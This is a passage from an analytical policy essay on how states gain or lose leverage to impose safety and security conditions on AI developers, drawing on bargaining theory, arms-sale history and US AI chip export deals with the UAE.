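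A home state can use its legal control over exports to directly reduce the value of the developer's alternative, which other governments cannot do. Suppose S is 100, A is 70 and M is 20, so the limit is 50. If the home state blocks exports of advanced chips to the rival host, and A falls to 30 as a result, the limit rises to 90. If it also forbids the developer to take its model weights abroad, A may fall to nearly zero.

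Selling chip licences therefore has a second drawback. When a home state lets another country build large data centres, it gives its own developers somewhere else to go, which weakens the safety conditions it can later impose on them. This can happen even if no chip reaches a barred party and the deal looks like a security success.

### After the data centre is built

Moving can become harder over time. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), Raymond Vernon, an economist who studied multinational companies, described how this changes their deals with host governments. Before a company opens a mine, it can choose among countries, so the host offers generous terms. Once the company has invested in the mine, it can't easily leave, and the host starts to demand more. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) wrote in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* that Vernon's "obsolescing bargain"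 was still the best-known model of how multinationals deal with host governments.

Sauvant and Wells (2021), in *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain*, argue that renegotiation no longer works for governments in natural resources, because international investment agreements protect companies from it. Governments therefore have to get the first contract right and include terms for later events. The same advice would apply to a host government that expected to add safety conditions once a data centre was running, if such an agreement covered the investment.

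Data centres also differ from mines in that their most expensive equipment quickly wears out or becomes outdated. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer spends 40 on a building and power supply and 60 on chips, and that another country would have offered equally good terms. Before construction, the host cannot impose any extra costs, because the developer would go to the other country. Just after construction, it can impose costs of up to 100, because the developer would have to spend that much to rebuild elsewhere. Once the chips are worthless, the developer must spend 60 on new chips to stay or 100 to rebuild elsewhere, so the limit drops to 40. The limit rises again if the developer installs new chips, but a developer that has already faced new demands will want protection against more before it does so.

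The falling price of older chips suggests that a host's hold over a developer can weaken within a few years. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports that rental rates for Nvidia's H100 fell from more than $8 an hour at their peak to around $2.50. In mid-December 2025 the H100 rented for $2.10 an hour and the older A100 for $1.35, which the centre interprets as little more than the cost of running them. Rental prices could recover in a chip shortage, and the host's hold over the developer would recover with them.

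Dependence on foreign chips weakens the host further. A country that seizes a mine can keep mining it, but one that seizes a data centre can't make the next generation of chips, and the chip maker's home state can refuse to license their export. This restrains a host only if it wants new chips more than it wants whatever it can take now. A host that copied a model's weights, as Aschenbrenner feared, might decide they were worth losing future shipments.

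The obsolescing bargain therefore applies to buildings and power supplies, but only partly to chips. It applies best to the United States, which hosts the largest data centres and controls the export of the chips inside them. Every data centre built there makes it more expensive for American developers to leave.

### Lower standards or higher ones?

When several governments compete for business that can relocate, each may relax its rules a little to attract it. In this "race to the bottom", all of them end up with weaker rules than they would have chosen together. AI companies often warn of something like this. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticises the argument, describes OpenAI warning that "regulatory arbitrage" would send AI development to countries with little oversight. It also quotes industry testimony about founders leaving for the United States and Dubai. Companies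 that want lighter rules have a reason to make such predictions, and the predictions don't show that anyone moves.

Governments sometimes use the same reasoning without any threat from a company. After the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks defended President Trump's decision to rescind the Biden administration's executive order on AI. He said the order had hamstrung American companies with no regard for whether China would restrict its own.

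Some of the best evidence of a race to the bottom concerns labour standards. Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati examined 135 countries between 1985 and 2002 and found that weaker labour rights in some countries led to weaker rights in others. The effect was clearer in how governments enforced their laws than in the laws themselves. If AI follows the same pattern, governments may keep a safety condition on paper but stop inspecting for compliance. Competition can also keep governments from adopting a rule in the first place, which is harder to observe than the weakening of an existing one. The political scientist Gareth Porter drew a similar distinction for pollution standards, between a race to the bottom and being "stuck at the bottom", in a 1999 article cited in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

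Competition can also push standards up. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect", after the state's strict limits on car emissions. Carmakers could not escape the limits by building elsewhere, because the rules applied to every new car sold in California. Firms that had already met the stricter standard had a reason to want it everywhere, since it put their competitors at a disadvantage. In 1990 Congress raised national standards to roughly California's level. Vogel's mechanism requires a large, rich market with strict rules, and producers who gain when other places copy those rules.

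In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), Columbia law professor Anu Bradford makes a broader argument about the European Union. She argues that a market sets standards for the world if it is large, chooses strict rules, and has regulators who can enforce them. The rules must also cover something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, and companies must find it cheaper to make one version of a product than several. The global reach of the EU's 2018 data protection law depended heavily on that last condition. Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers worldwide, while Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe to terms governed by American law.

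A rule about where and how a developer trains its models is vulnerable to a race to the bottom, because the developer can train them elsewhere. A rule about models offered to a country's residents is harder to escape, and developers may apply it everywhere if separate versions cost too much. Safety built in during training stays with the model in every country, while limits on who may use it, or a delay before release, can apply in only one. But separating customers can be difficult, as Anthropic found when the US government ordered it to exclude foreigners. The EU's AI Act is the main test of Bradford's theory for frontier models.

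A foreign market's leverage follows the same formula as a home state's, but S is only what the developer earns in that market, M is close to zero, and A is what the developer could earn by using the same chips to serve other customers. A developer short of chips may have customers waiting elsewhere and lose little by withdrawing, so the Brussels effect should be weakest when compute is scarce.

A state that can't regulate a developer may still regulate the local firms that adapt the developer's models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models this arrangement and finds that weak rules on those firms alone can make the final product less safe. In the model, appropriate standards for both the developer and the adapting firms improve safety and performance compared with no regulation, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

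### When governments stop asking

A government will not use its leverage to impose safety conditions if it has decided they would slow its own side down. Formal models of AI races describe this loss of will, which can happen even when no developer has an alternative deal.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that each choose between racing and a moratorium. A country's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, so W measures how much winning matters. If the countries are evenly matched and the speed advantage from racing (B) is 1, a country that races while the other pauses wins 73 per cent of the time instead of 50.

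Now suppose each country that races adds an independent 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. A country then does better by racing only if W is above about 0.55 when the other country pauses, or above about 0.49 when the other country races. Between those values, each country does best by copying the other, so both could end up pausing or both could end up racing. Above 0.55 both race, although both would be better off if neither did. Exclusive access to the winner's model raises W, and a believable promise to share access lowers it.

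*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that competitors always deploy too early, even if each fully counts its own loss from a catastrophe, because neither counts the other's equal loss. Checking each other's research slows the race during development but makes it less stable near the end, when one side may be about to break away.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find more scope for restraint. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the danger depends on how far the leader has gone past the safety threshold. In one pattern of play, the lagging firm always races, while the leader races to a chosen distance past the threshold and then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises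 two of their results: firms can keep racing forever if the risk of disaster is low but not if it is high, and restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. A government that wants a rival to hold back may therefore benefit from revealing its own models' capabilities to that rival.

The same paper separates three reasons for racing: impatience, harm that falls partly on others, and the contest for the prize. Common safety terms could reduce the last two but would do little about a state that simply wants the benefits of AI soon.

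There is some evidence that people behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain the choices. The players were individuals in a simplified game, so the result is better evidence of the direction of the pressure than of how strongly it would act on a government.

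### Predictions to check

- A rival offer weakens a state's conditions only if, after the cost of moving, it is better than the deal the developer already has. If conditions weaken sooner, the developer is bluffing successfully or earning money while the talks continue.
- Home states that control chips and exports can impose costlier conditions than host states or foreign markets can.
- When leverage falls, a government gives up the conditions it values least. Safety conditions will go before security conditions if the government cares more about keeping chips from a rival than about how its customers use them.
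- A host gains leverage once a data centre is built and loses part of it whenever the chips need replacing.
- A large market raises safety standards elsewhere when separate versions of a model are expensive and the developer has chips to spare.
- A government that thinks its side is falling behind will relax its conditions even if no developer threatens to leave.

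## What did competition among arms suppliers do to the terms of sale?

Arms makers have long sold to rival states, and buyers have switched suppliers when they disliked the terms. Competition usually got buyers lower prices, easier credit or better technology. Its effect on the political conditions attached to sales varied more, and depended largely on whether another supplier offered something nearly as good.

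### One salesman and three navies

In the 1880s the Swedish arms maker Thorsten Nordenfelt built some of the first submarines that a navy could buy. The major powers were not interested, but his agent, Basil Zaharoff, sold the first boat to Greece in 1886 on generous credit. Zaharoff then persuaded the Ottomans that the Greek submarine was a threat, and they bought two. Russia, now concerned about Ottoman submarines in the Black Sea, ordered a larger one.

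The boats were close to useless. The Ottoman *Abdül Hamid* was the first submarine to fire a torpedo under water, but it was so unstable that the navy hardly used it. The Russian boat ran aground off Denmark during delivery in 1888, and Russia refused to pay. The sales are documented, but accounts of Zaharoff's sales talk come mostly from later biographers who favored colorful stories.

If the story is right, Zaharoff had found that selling a submarine to Greece made one worth more to the Ottomans, so it was profitable to sell to the first customer cheaply. The simple two-state auction example leaves out this effect. No government's conditions prevented the sales either. Britain, where the later boats came from, put few limits on warship exports in peacetime.

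### Argentina makes the shipyards bid three times

In 1907 Brazil ordered dreadnoughts, battleships of a new type that made older ones obsolete. Its rival Argentina decided in 1908 to buy its own and asked for bids. Fifteen shipyards in five countries responded. Argentina twice rejected all the bids and wrote the best features of the designs into the requirements for the next round. The builders were furious, because designing a battleship was expensive and each round revealed their ideas to their competitors. A British naval architect complained that Argentina had spread British practice to shipyards all over the world.

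In January 1910 Argentina ordered two ships from Fore River, a Massachusetts yard that had bid lowest. Competitors accused it of bidding below cost. The US government had also helped by removing its tariff on Argentine hides and letting the yard offer the most advanced torpedo tubes and gun-aiming equipment. President Taft told Congress that year that the State Department deserved much of the credit for the order.

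Argentina had not asked anyone to drop a political condition, but competition still loosened control over technology. The United States gave Argentina's navy some of its best technology to win work for a shipyard, and Argentina might pass it on. Three bills to sell the ships came before Argentina's congress in 1914, but all failed.

In 1913 Brazil put its third dreadnought up for sale while a British yard was still building it. Several navies were interested, including those of Greece and the Ottoman Empire, and the Ottomans bought it in December for £2.75 million. This is about as close as the arms trade has come to an auction between rivals for a single powerful weapon. Britain seized the ship in August 1914, as the First World War began, before handing it over to the Ottoman crew that had arrived to collect it. Later that month Germany transferred two of its own warships to the Ottomans.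 Britain could overrule the sale because the ship was being built there, but it could not stop Germany from supplying the Ottomans instead.

Governments still compete on finance. In 2002 the US Congress authorised a loan of up to $3.8 billion to Poland, repayable over 15 years, for 48 F-16 fighters and their equipment. *U.S. Arms Transfers as a Geoeconomic Vector* (Kuokštytė, 2025) reports that officials thought the loan necessary to beat a joint British and Swedish offer and a French one. Poland bought the F-16s. The previous American loan of this kind, in 1998, had been for only $100 million.

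### Egypt refuses American conditions

In 1950 the United States, Britain and France agreed to limit an arms race between Israel and its neighbours by coordinating their arms sales to the Middle East. This worked only as long as no other supplier sold arms to the region.

Gamal Abdel Nasser, who took power in Egypt in the early 1950s, wanted American weapons. US military aid required recipients to use the weapons only for defence and to accept a US military mission. Nasser refused the mission because Britain had only just agreed to withdraw its troops from the Suez Canal, and he did not want American officers to replace them. After an Israeli raid on Gaza in February 1955, he asked to buy about $27 million of arms instead of receiving them as aid. The United States wanted payment in dollars, which Egypt was short of. Nasser warned that he would turn to the Soviet Union for weapons, but American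 officials suspected he was bluffing.

In September 1955 Egypt followed through on its threat and announced that it would buy Soviet weapons through Czechoslovakia. The deal was worth at least $83 million, and by some estimates several times that. Moscow accepted payment in cotton and did not demand a supervisory mission.

The Soviet offer was better for Egypt than the American terms, which is the test bargaining theory sets for an outside option. The United States did not weaken its conditions on arms, but it lost the sale, so the conditions restrained nobody. It then tried to buy influence another way, joining Britain in December 1955 in an offer to help pay for the Aswan High Dam. By March 1956 President Eisenhower had approved a secret policy of reducing Nasser's influence, and in July the two countries withdrew the dam offer. France, meanwhile, was selling Israel jets and tanks, and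 little remained of the three Western suppliers' restraint.

### Turkey buys Russian missiles

Turkey, a NATO member, spent years looking for a long-range air-defence system and wanted to learn how to build its own. The United States offered its Patriot missiles, but without the technology transfer Turkey asked for. In 2017 Turkey agreed to buy the Russian S-400 system.

Turkey was also a partner in the F-35, an American stealth fighter, and the United States warned Turkey that it could not have both the F-35 and the Russian S-400 air defence system. Russian radar working alongside the aircraft might help Russia learn how to detect it. The United States enforced this security condition. It removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in July 2019, within a week of the first S-400 parts arriving, and imposed sanctions in 2020.

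The penalty was large. Newdick (2026), in *Turkey’s F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s*, reports that Turkey had planned to buy as many as 100 F-35s. Turkish companies made more than 900 components and did an estimated 6 to 7 per cent of the programme's industrial work. The Pentagon found other suppliers and had largely phased out the Turkish contracts by 2022.

Turkey then threatened to buy Russian fighters. *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023), a study by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, notes that many observers took this for a bargaining tactic because Turkey had invested heavily in maintaining its American F-16s. Turkey did not switch to Russian aircraft, but pressed Washington for more F-16s and held off activating the S-400 for fear of further sanctions. It has since arranged to buy 20 Eurofighter Typhoons and is developing its own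 stealth fighter.

The dispute was still unresolved in early December 2026. In July, President Trump had said he would lift the sanctions and might sell Turkey the F-35 (Pamuk and Hayatsever 2026, *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets*). On 1 December he announced that Turkey had agreed to "get rid of" the missiles and would receive the jets, but the State Department told Newdick that the American position had not changed. A law passed for the 2020 fiscal year forbids transferring F-35s to Turkey while it possesses the S-400, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted to verify that the missiles were gone before moving ahead. Nobody had publicly named a country that would take the missiles.

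The condition therefore failed to prevent the purchase, but it has kept the F-35 out of Turkey for more than seven years. It has lasted partly because Congress wrote it into law. A president who wants to sell the aircraft can't simply give up the condition in negotiations, as he could if it were only his own policy.

### The UAE walks away from the F-35

The United Arab Emirates agreed in 2020 to establish relations with Israel, and the first Trump administration offered it F-35s soon afterwards. Gould (2020), in *Will Trump sell F-35s to the UAE?*, described the sale as moving at "breakneck speed" towards Congress, which might block it. The package included 50 F-35s, drones and munitions, for about $23 billion. The two governments signed the deal in January 2021, on the last day of Trump's first term.

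The Biden administration kept open the US offer to sell F-35 fighters to the UAE but wanted assurances that China would not learn the aircraft's secrets. It pressed the UAE to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from its telecoms network, and it wanted limits on how the UAE could operate the jets. In December 2021 the UAE suspended the talks, citing technical requirements, restrictions on its sovereignty and cost. That month it ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France.

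The UAE has kept up all three relationships. In April 2024 it sent defence officials to both Beijing and Washington within a few weeks, while making little progress towards getting the F-35 (Gosselin-Malo, 2024, *Emirati F-35 prospects languish amid high-stakes Chinese, US courting*). Al-Monitor's *UAE-China air drills deepen with fourth Falcon Shield exercise* (2026) describes preparations for a fourth joint air exercise with China in four years. In October 2026 the UAE made another deal with France over the F5, a newer version of the Rafale (Rahman and Rose, 2026, *UAE and France deepen defence ties with Rafale F5 fighter-jet deal*).

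The American condition did its narrow job, since China can't study an F-35 that the UAE doesn't have. But it did not separate the UAE from China, and it sent a large order to France. The Rafale is not a stealth aircraft, so the UAE gave up something real to avoid the terms. (Washington later faced similar worries about China when the UAE wanted advanced AI chips.)

Saudi Arabia may get easier treatment than the UAE. By September 2026 the Trump administration had approved a possible $24.3 billion sale of 48 F-35s to Riyadh, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Sets Terms for Iran Deal*. Ynet's *US intelligence fears China could access F-35 technology in $24B Saudi deal* (2026) reports that Pentagon assessments had warned that Saudi military ties with Beijing and Chinese telecoms equipment could expose the jet's technology. Similar fears held up the Emirati sale. Washington could still insist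 on protections before it delivers any aircraft.

### The Nye Committee

In all these modern cases, governments decide who may buy. That was less true before the 1930s, when private firms did much of the selling. Their methods became a political scandal in the United States. A special Senate committee under Gerald Nye of North Dakota investigated the munitions industry from April 1934 to February 1936, questioning some 200 witnesses and examining the companies' correspondence.

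The committee found that arms firms had bribed foreign officials and that some had divided markets among themselves instead of competing. Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, had agreed to divide markets with the British firm Vickers and had paid commissions to Zaharoff. The US Army and Navy had sometimes helped companies sell abroad. Salesmen also used one country's order to sell to its neighbour, and firms supplied both Bolivia and Paraguay when the two were at war or close to it. The submarine story therefore described a common sales method, whether or not the biographers embroidered it.

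The committee conceded in its report that the evidence did not show that arms makers alone had started wars, but it objected to leaving them free to frighten countries into arming. Nye went further in public and blamed bankers and arms makers for drawing the United States into the First World War. American banks had lent the Allies about $2.3 billion and Germany $27 million before the country entered the war, but this doesn't prove that the loans caused the decision to enter. Most historians give more weight to Germany's submarine attacks on shipping. In his 1963 history of the inquiry, John Wiltz concluded that it had failed to prove the popular theory that "merchants of death" caused the war. The Senate stopped funding the committee after Nye accused the late President Woodrow Wilson of having misled the country about the Allies' secret treaties.

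The inquiry had a lasting effect on who sets the terms of sale. The Neutrality Act of 1935 required American arms makers to register with the government and get a licence for each export. A firm could still look for the highest bidder, but it needed its government's permission to sell.

### Do weapons buy compliance?

Governments often justify an arms sale by saying it will give them influence over the buyer. If that were generally true, a supplier could relax its conditions at the time of sale and get its way later. Sullivan, Tessman and Li (2011) tested the idea on American military aid in *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation*. They measured each government's cooperation with the United States using events data, which record individual actions and statements by governments. They controlled for how similar the two countries' preferences already were, to avoid attributing existing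 agreement with Washington to aid. Their statistical models also allowed for aid and cooperation affecting each other, and for how the United States selects recipients.

With limited exceptions, more military aid led to less cooperation. A summary for policymakers, Scholars Strategy Network's *Is Military Aid an Effective Tool for U.S. Foreign Policy?*, adds that the data covered 1990 to 2004 and that recipients cooperated less than countries that got no military aid. The United States also tended to raise aid after a recipient became less cooperative and to cut it after a recipient became more cooperative, the opposite of using aid to reward cooperation.

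The pattern best fits what the researchers call reverse leverage. The United States gives a lot of aid to countries that it needs for bases, oil or intelligence, and these countries know that it can't easily replace them. A second theory, that governments defy a patron to avoid looking like its puppets, fits less well, and the theory that aid buys influence fits worst. But aid differs from a sale, and statistical controls may not remove every reason why the United States sends weapons to difficult partners. The study also measures cooperation in general, so a supplier that asks for one specific thing might do better.

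Suppliers appear to have done somewhat better with specific demands. *Do Arms Have Influence?* (Sadykova, 2016) reports John Sislin's count of 191 American attempts between 1950 and 1992 to use arms to influence a recipient's policy. Of these, 58 per cent failed and the rest had at least some success. The count probably misses cases in which a buyer complied before being threatened.

Sadykova's own study, a master's thesis, measured American weapons by their technical capabilities instead of their price. Countries that received more capable aircraft cooperated more. The link was clearest for transport aircraft but did not appear for every type of weapon. Arms may also help suppliers win diplomatic support. PONARS Eurasia's *United We Stand with Russia* analyses two United Nations votes in March and April 2022 on the war in Ukraine, and concludes that Russian arms sales, foreign aid and propaganda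 affected countries' positions. However, a General Assembly vote is a fairly easy favour to return because it requires little of a government.

Buyers can also use the relationship to put pressure on the supplier. In *Arms for influence?*, Spindel (2023) uses American archives to show how allies sought more weapons by claiming that Washington was neglecting them. Taiwan succeeded and Pakistan did not, which she explains by their different records of loyalty. In the mid-1960s, Jordan's King Hussein instead repeatedly raised the possibility of accepting Soviet weapons. Although American officials thought Jordan was truly pro-Western, they armed it because they feared how losing it would look.

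A threat like Hussein's works partly because suppliers readily believe it. The Stimson Center argues that the slogan "if we don't sell it, someone else will" encourages a "race to the bottom", in which the United States keeps loosening its conditions to save relationships that may not be worth saving. The supplier overestimates the buyer's alternatives and gives up conditions it could have kept.

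### Spare parts

Spindel quotes a vice-president of the American arms maker Lockheed Martin as saying that the buyer of an aeroplane also buys "a supplier and a supply line". A modern fighter needs parts, software, munitions and trained mechanics for decades. A supplier that drops its conditions to win an order might therefore be able to reimpose them once the buyer depends on it.

Suppose an American fighter is worth 100 to a buyer and a French one is worth 90, at the same price. Before the buyer signs, the American government can impose conditions that reduce the fighter's value to the buyer by up to 10. Once the buyer has trained its pilots and built its workshops around the American aircraft, switching to the French one would cost 40, which raises the limit to 50. This is Vernon's obsolescing bargain in reverse, because here the customer has made the investment.

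Pakistan, for example, has bought Chinese weapons since the 1960s and builds a fighter jointly with China, yet according to the Stimson Center it has made narrow concessions to Washington to keep its F-16s supplied. It still depends on the United States to maintain them. Cippolicy's *Arms Without Leverage* reports that in December 2025 the United States approved a $686 million package that almost entirely covers upgrades and upkeep for those aircraft.

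However, this leverage can achieve little when a buyer cares enough about what the supplier wants it to give up. In 1990 the United States cut off military aid to Pakistan because of its nuclear weapons programme, and withheld F-16s that Pakistan had already paid for. Pakistan still tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

Buyers can also get around a cut-off. Iran lost its American supplier after the 1979 revolution but kept some of its F-14 fighters flying for decades by taking parts from other aircraft, smuggling parts in and making its own. Turkey built up its arms industry after an American embargo from 1975 to 1978, and the Stimson Center reports that the foreign share of Turkey's defence equipment has since fallen from 70 to 30 per cent.

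A supplier that uses its leverage can lose the customer. Egypt began building up its forces with Soviet arms in 1955, after Moscow asked for less in return than Washington, and by the 1970s it depended on Moscow to maintain them. As relations worsened, the Soviet Union tried to use that dependence by holding back spare parts. President Anwar Sadat cancelled the two countries' friendship treaty in 1976, and Egypt went on to become a major recipient of American arms.

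*The Risks and Rewards of Arms and Influence* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation, tries to explain why some clients give in when a patron cuts off arms while others leave. It traces repeated cut-offs in Iraq from 1958 to 1982 and Pakistan from 1947 to 1981, using records from six supplier countries. The client's response depends on whether it has another source for the weapons it needs and whether it believes its patron cares about its security. Depending on the combination, it may comply, bargain, put up with the shortage or find new suppliers.

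A supplier keeps some power after the sale if the buyer depends on it for upkeep, but mainly over narrow matters that the buyer can concede with little loss. Turkey, for example, has left its Russian missiles inactive. A supplier therefore takes a large risk if it gives up an important condition to win an order and expects to recover it later.

### Where AI differs from arms

Frontier AI resembles advanced fighter jets. Only a few suppliers make the best systems, their home states can block exports, and customers worry about what their rivals have. Fighters also need a continuing supply of parts, just as AI systems need new chips and better models.

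Switching suppliers is probably much easier with AI than with arms. An air force takes years to change its main fighter, whereas a ministry that uses a model over the internet can often move to a competitor's model by changing some software and testing the results. A developer's hold over such a customer therefore depends more on having a better model than on the customer's past investment. A developer would have a stronger hold over a military that had built classified systems around its model.

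A supplier has even less leverage over a customer that has its own copy of the weights. A fleet of aircraft gradually stops flying without spare parts, but weights don't wear out, so the customer can keep using an ageing model as long as it has chips to run it.

Limits on use are easier to enforce on an AI model that stays on the developer's servers than on exported weapons. The United States can forbid a buyer from using a fighter jet in a particular war, but it usually finds out about a breach only afterwards, and must then decide whether to punish an ally.

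The largest difference between arms sales and frontier AI access is the purpose of the conditions. Arms suppliers mostly restrict who may have a weapon, where it may go and how the buyer may use it. Buyers usually insist that it works safely, because their own crews will suffer if it doesn't. Russia, for example, refused to pay for a submarine that ran aground. With a frontier model, much of the harm from poor testing could fall on people in other countries, so a buyer has less reason to demand the tests. The history of arms sales is therefore better evidence about security conditions than about safety conditions, which may be easier to bargain away because fewer buyers would object to losing them.

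## What conditions did the United States obtain for AI chips sold to the Gulf?

The United States has used AI chips to bargain with the United Arab Emirates since 2023. It got the UAE's main AI company to cut ties with China and obtained large investment pledges and help in a war. In return, it went from approving each shipment to letting the UAE government and selected companies import chips freely. Nearly all the public terms concern money or keeping chips away from China. The only term resembling a safety condition came from a deal between two companies.

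| Date | What the United States gave | What it got or required | Terms on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Nothing; it began requiring licences | Power to refuse each sale | None |
| April 2024 | Support for Microsoft's investment in G42 | Removal of Chinese equipment, limits on sharing technology | A general promise of responsible AI |
| January 2025 | Chip quotas for most countries | Security standards for data centres | None, though it controlled copies of model weights |
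| May 2025 | End of the quotas, and a framework for up to 500,000 chips a year | Matching investment, promises to prevent diversion | None made public |
| November 2025 | Up to 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain | Security and reporting requirements, progress on investment | None made public |
| July 2026 | Chips without individual licences for the UAE government and approved firms | Help against Iran, renewed investment pledges | None |

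### G42 gives up Huawei

In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to many more countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* that the department also began requiring a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

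The requirement gave Washington leverage over G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. G42 sold its investments in Chinese technology firms and agreed to remove equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, from its systems. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. *The New York Times* reported that G42 would also need permission before sharing the technology with other governments or armed forces.

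The UAE had resisted similar demands about Huawei in the F-35 talks, when it could buy fighter jets from France instead, but nobody else sold chips as good as Nvidia's. The contrast supports the outside option principle, although the UAE may also have agreed this time because removing Huawei from one company is much easier than removing it from a national telecoms network.

In a binding agreement, Microsoft and G42 assured the US and UAE governments that they would follow best practices for secure and responsible AI. This is the closest any of the Gulf deals came to a safety condition. But the companies did not publish the agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether it requires testing models or holding back dangerous ones.

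### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to replace case-by-case bargaining with a worldwide system. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 let 18 close allies buy chips freely, continued to shut out China, and set quotas for most other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Officials would normally approve licences until a country reached its quota and refuse them afterwards, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The basic quota up to 2027 was equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

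Companies could exceed the quota if their data centres met security standards. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2025) listed these rules among the main changes, along with licences for exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models (those with unpublished weights). Large American cloud companies would also have had to place no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing capacity in any one quota country. This limit would have partly addressed Leopold Aschenbrenner's fear that a Gulf host could seize a large share of the world's AI chips.

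None of these rules required tests or limited what a model could do. But the security standards and the controls on weights would have made it harder to steal a dangerous model or sell it abroad.

The quotas never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). The government did not formally remove most of the rule until 19 November 2026. The removed part included the controls on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

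### Half a million chips a year

After the quotas ended, the Gulf states still needed licences to buy chips under the 2023 requirement. But ending the quotas removed an obstacle to a separate deal between the United States and the United Arab Emirates. On 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the two governments agreed a framework for a 5-gigawatt AI campus there, starting with 1 gigawatt. It would be the largest such facility outside the United States, according to Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*.

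According to press reports, up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips would go to the UAE each year, a fifth of them to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres there. G42's 100,000 chips a year would have been at least twice the total that the Diffusion Rule's basic quota allowed the whole country up to 2027. In return, the UAE promised to fund matching data centres in the United States and to prevent the chips from being diverted.

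Few chips arrived in the following months. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), which opposes the later easing, the Commerce Department reportedly held back approvals while it pressed the UAE to deliver on its investment pledges. Microsoft said it got licences in September 2025 for its own data centres in the UAE. On 19 November, Commerce approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, which had said earlier that day that it planned to buy 600,000. The approved chips were enough to fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each country.

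Commerce said the approvals came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) adds that some Emirati companies had set up special compliance systems to meet American demands on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion. Washington could enforce these conditions by withholding the next shipment. By July 2026, G42 had received only a "first batch" of chips.

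### What the July 2026 rule changed

On 10 July 2026, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, moved the UAE into a group of countries that includes many close American allies (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026). The change made it easier to export many military and civilian goods there, but AI chips still need a licence unless everyone who will receive or use them in the UAE is on an approved list.

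That list covers all UAE government agencies, including the armed forces. It also includes G42, its subsidiary Core42, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Other companies can apply to join, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days. The rule sets no limit on how many chips an approved recipient can import.

G42 and Core42 have less secure approval than the others because theirs expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become "U.S. companies", a phrase that Morgan Lewis notes BIS did not define. Just Security's description of G42's access as "near-unfettered" is therefore accurate now but may not be after that date.

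Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the press release announcing the change, cited the UAE's support for the American campaign against Iran (Operation Epic Fury), its status as a major defence partner and its commitment to prevent diversion. The UAE reaffirmed its promise to match its own data-centre building with investment in the United States. Emirati officials reportedly also promised that Americans would own most of G42. Just Security found no new security commitments and no visible concession on the UAE's relations with China or Russia.

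The rule does not require anyone to test models, report accidents or limit what models may do. An older, narrow restriction on use still applies. Exporters may need a licence if they know that the chips will be used to train a model for a Chinese company and that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

Losing individual licences may matter more for safety than anything in the text, because each application gave Commerce a chance to add conditions, including safety conditions that nobody had thought of in 2023. BIS expects about 50 fewer applications a year across all the goods affected, and estimates that this will save $950 in paperwork.

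Washington has since restored one security condition. Just Security had warned that Chinese companies could use chips in the UAE over the internet, because the limits on such remote access were part of the licences that approved firms no longer needed. In November 2026 BIS issued a worldwide rule on remote access, announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than the equivalent of roughly 760 H100s. BIS had specified in July that being on the approved list does not override such controls, so the new limit should apply to G42 too.

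### Would China have sold chips instead?

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, was the best-known defender of the 2025 deals. He argued that the United States would win the AI race if most of the world used American chips and models, and that refusing to sell would leave the market to Huawei. He accepted that Chinese chips were behind but expected Huawei to start exporting soon. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, had made a similar argument against the Diffusion Rule in February 2025, warning that quotas would push countries towards Chinese suppliers. Microsoft had plenty to gain from this argument, though it may still be right.

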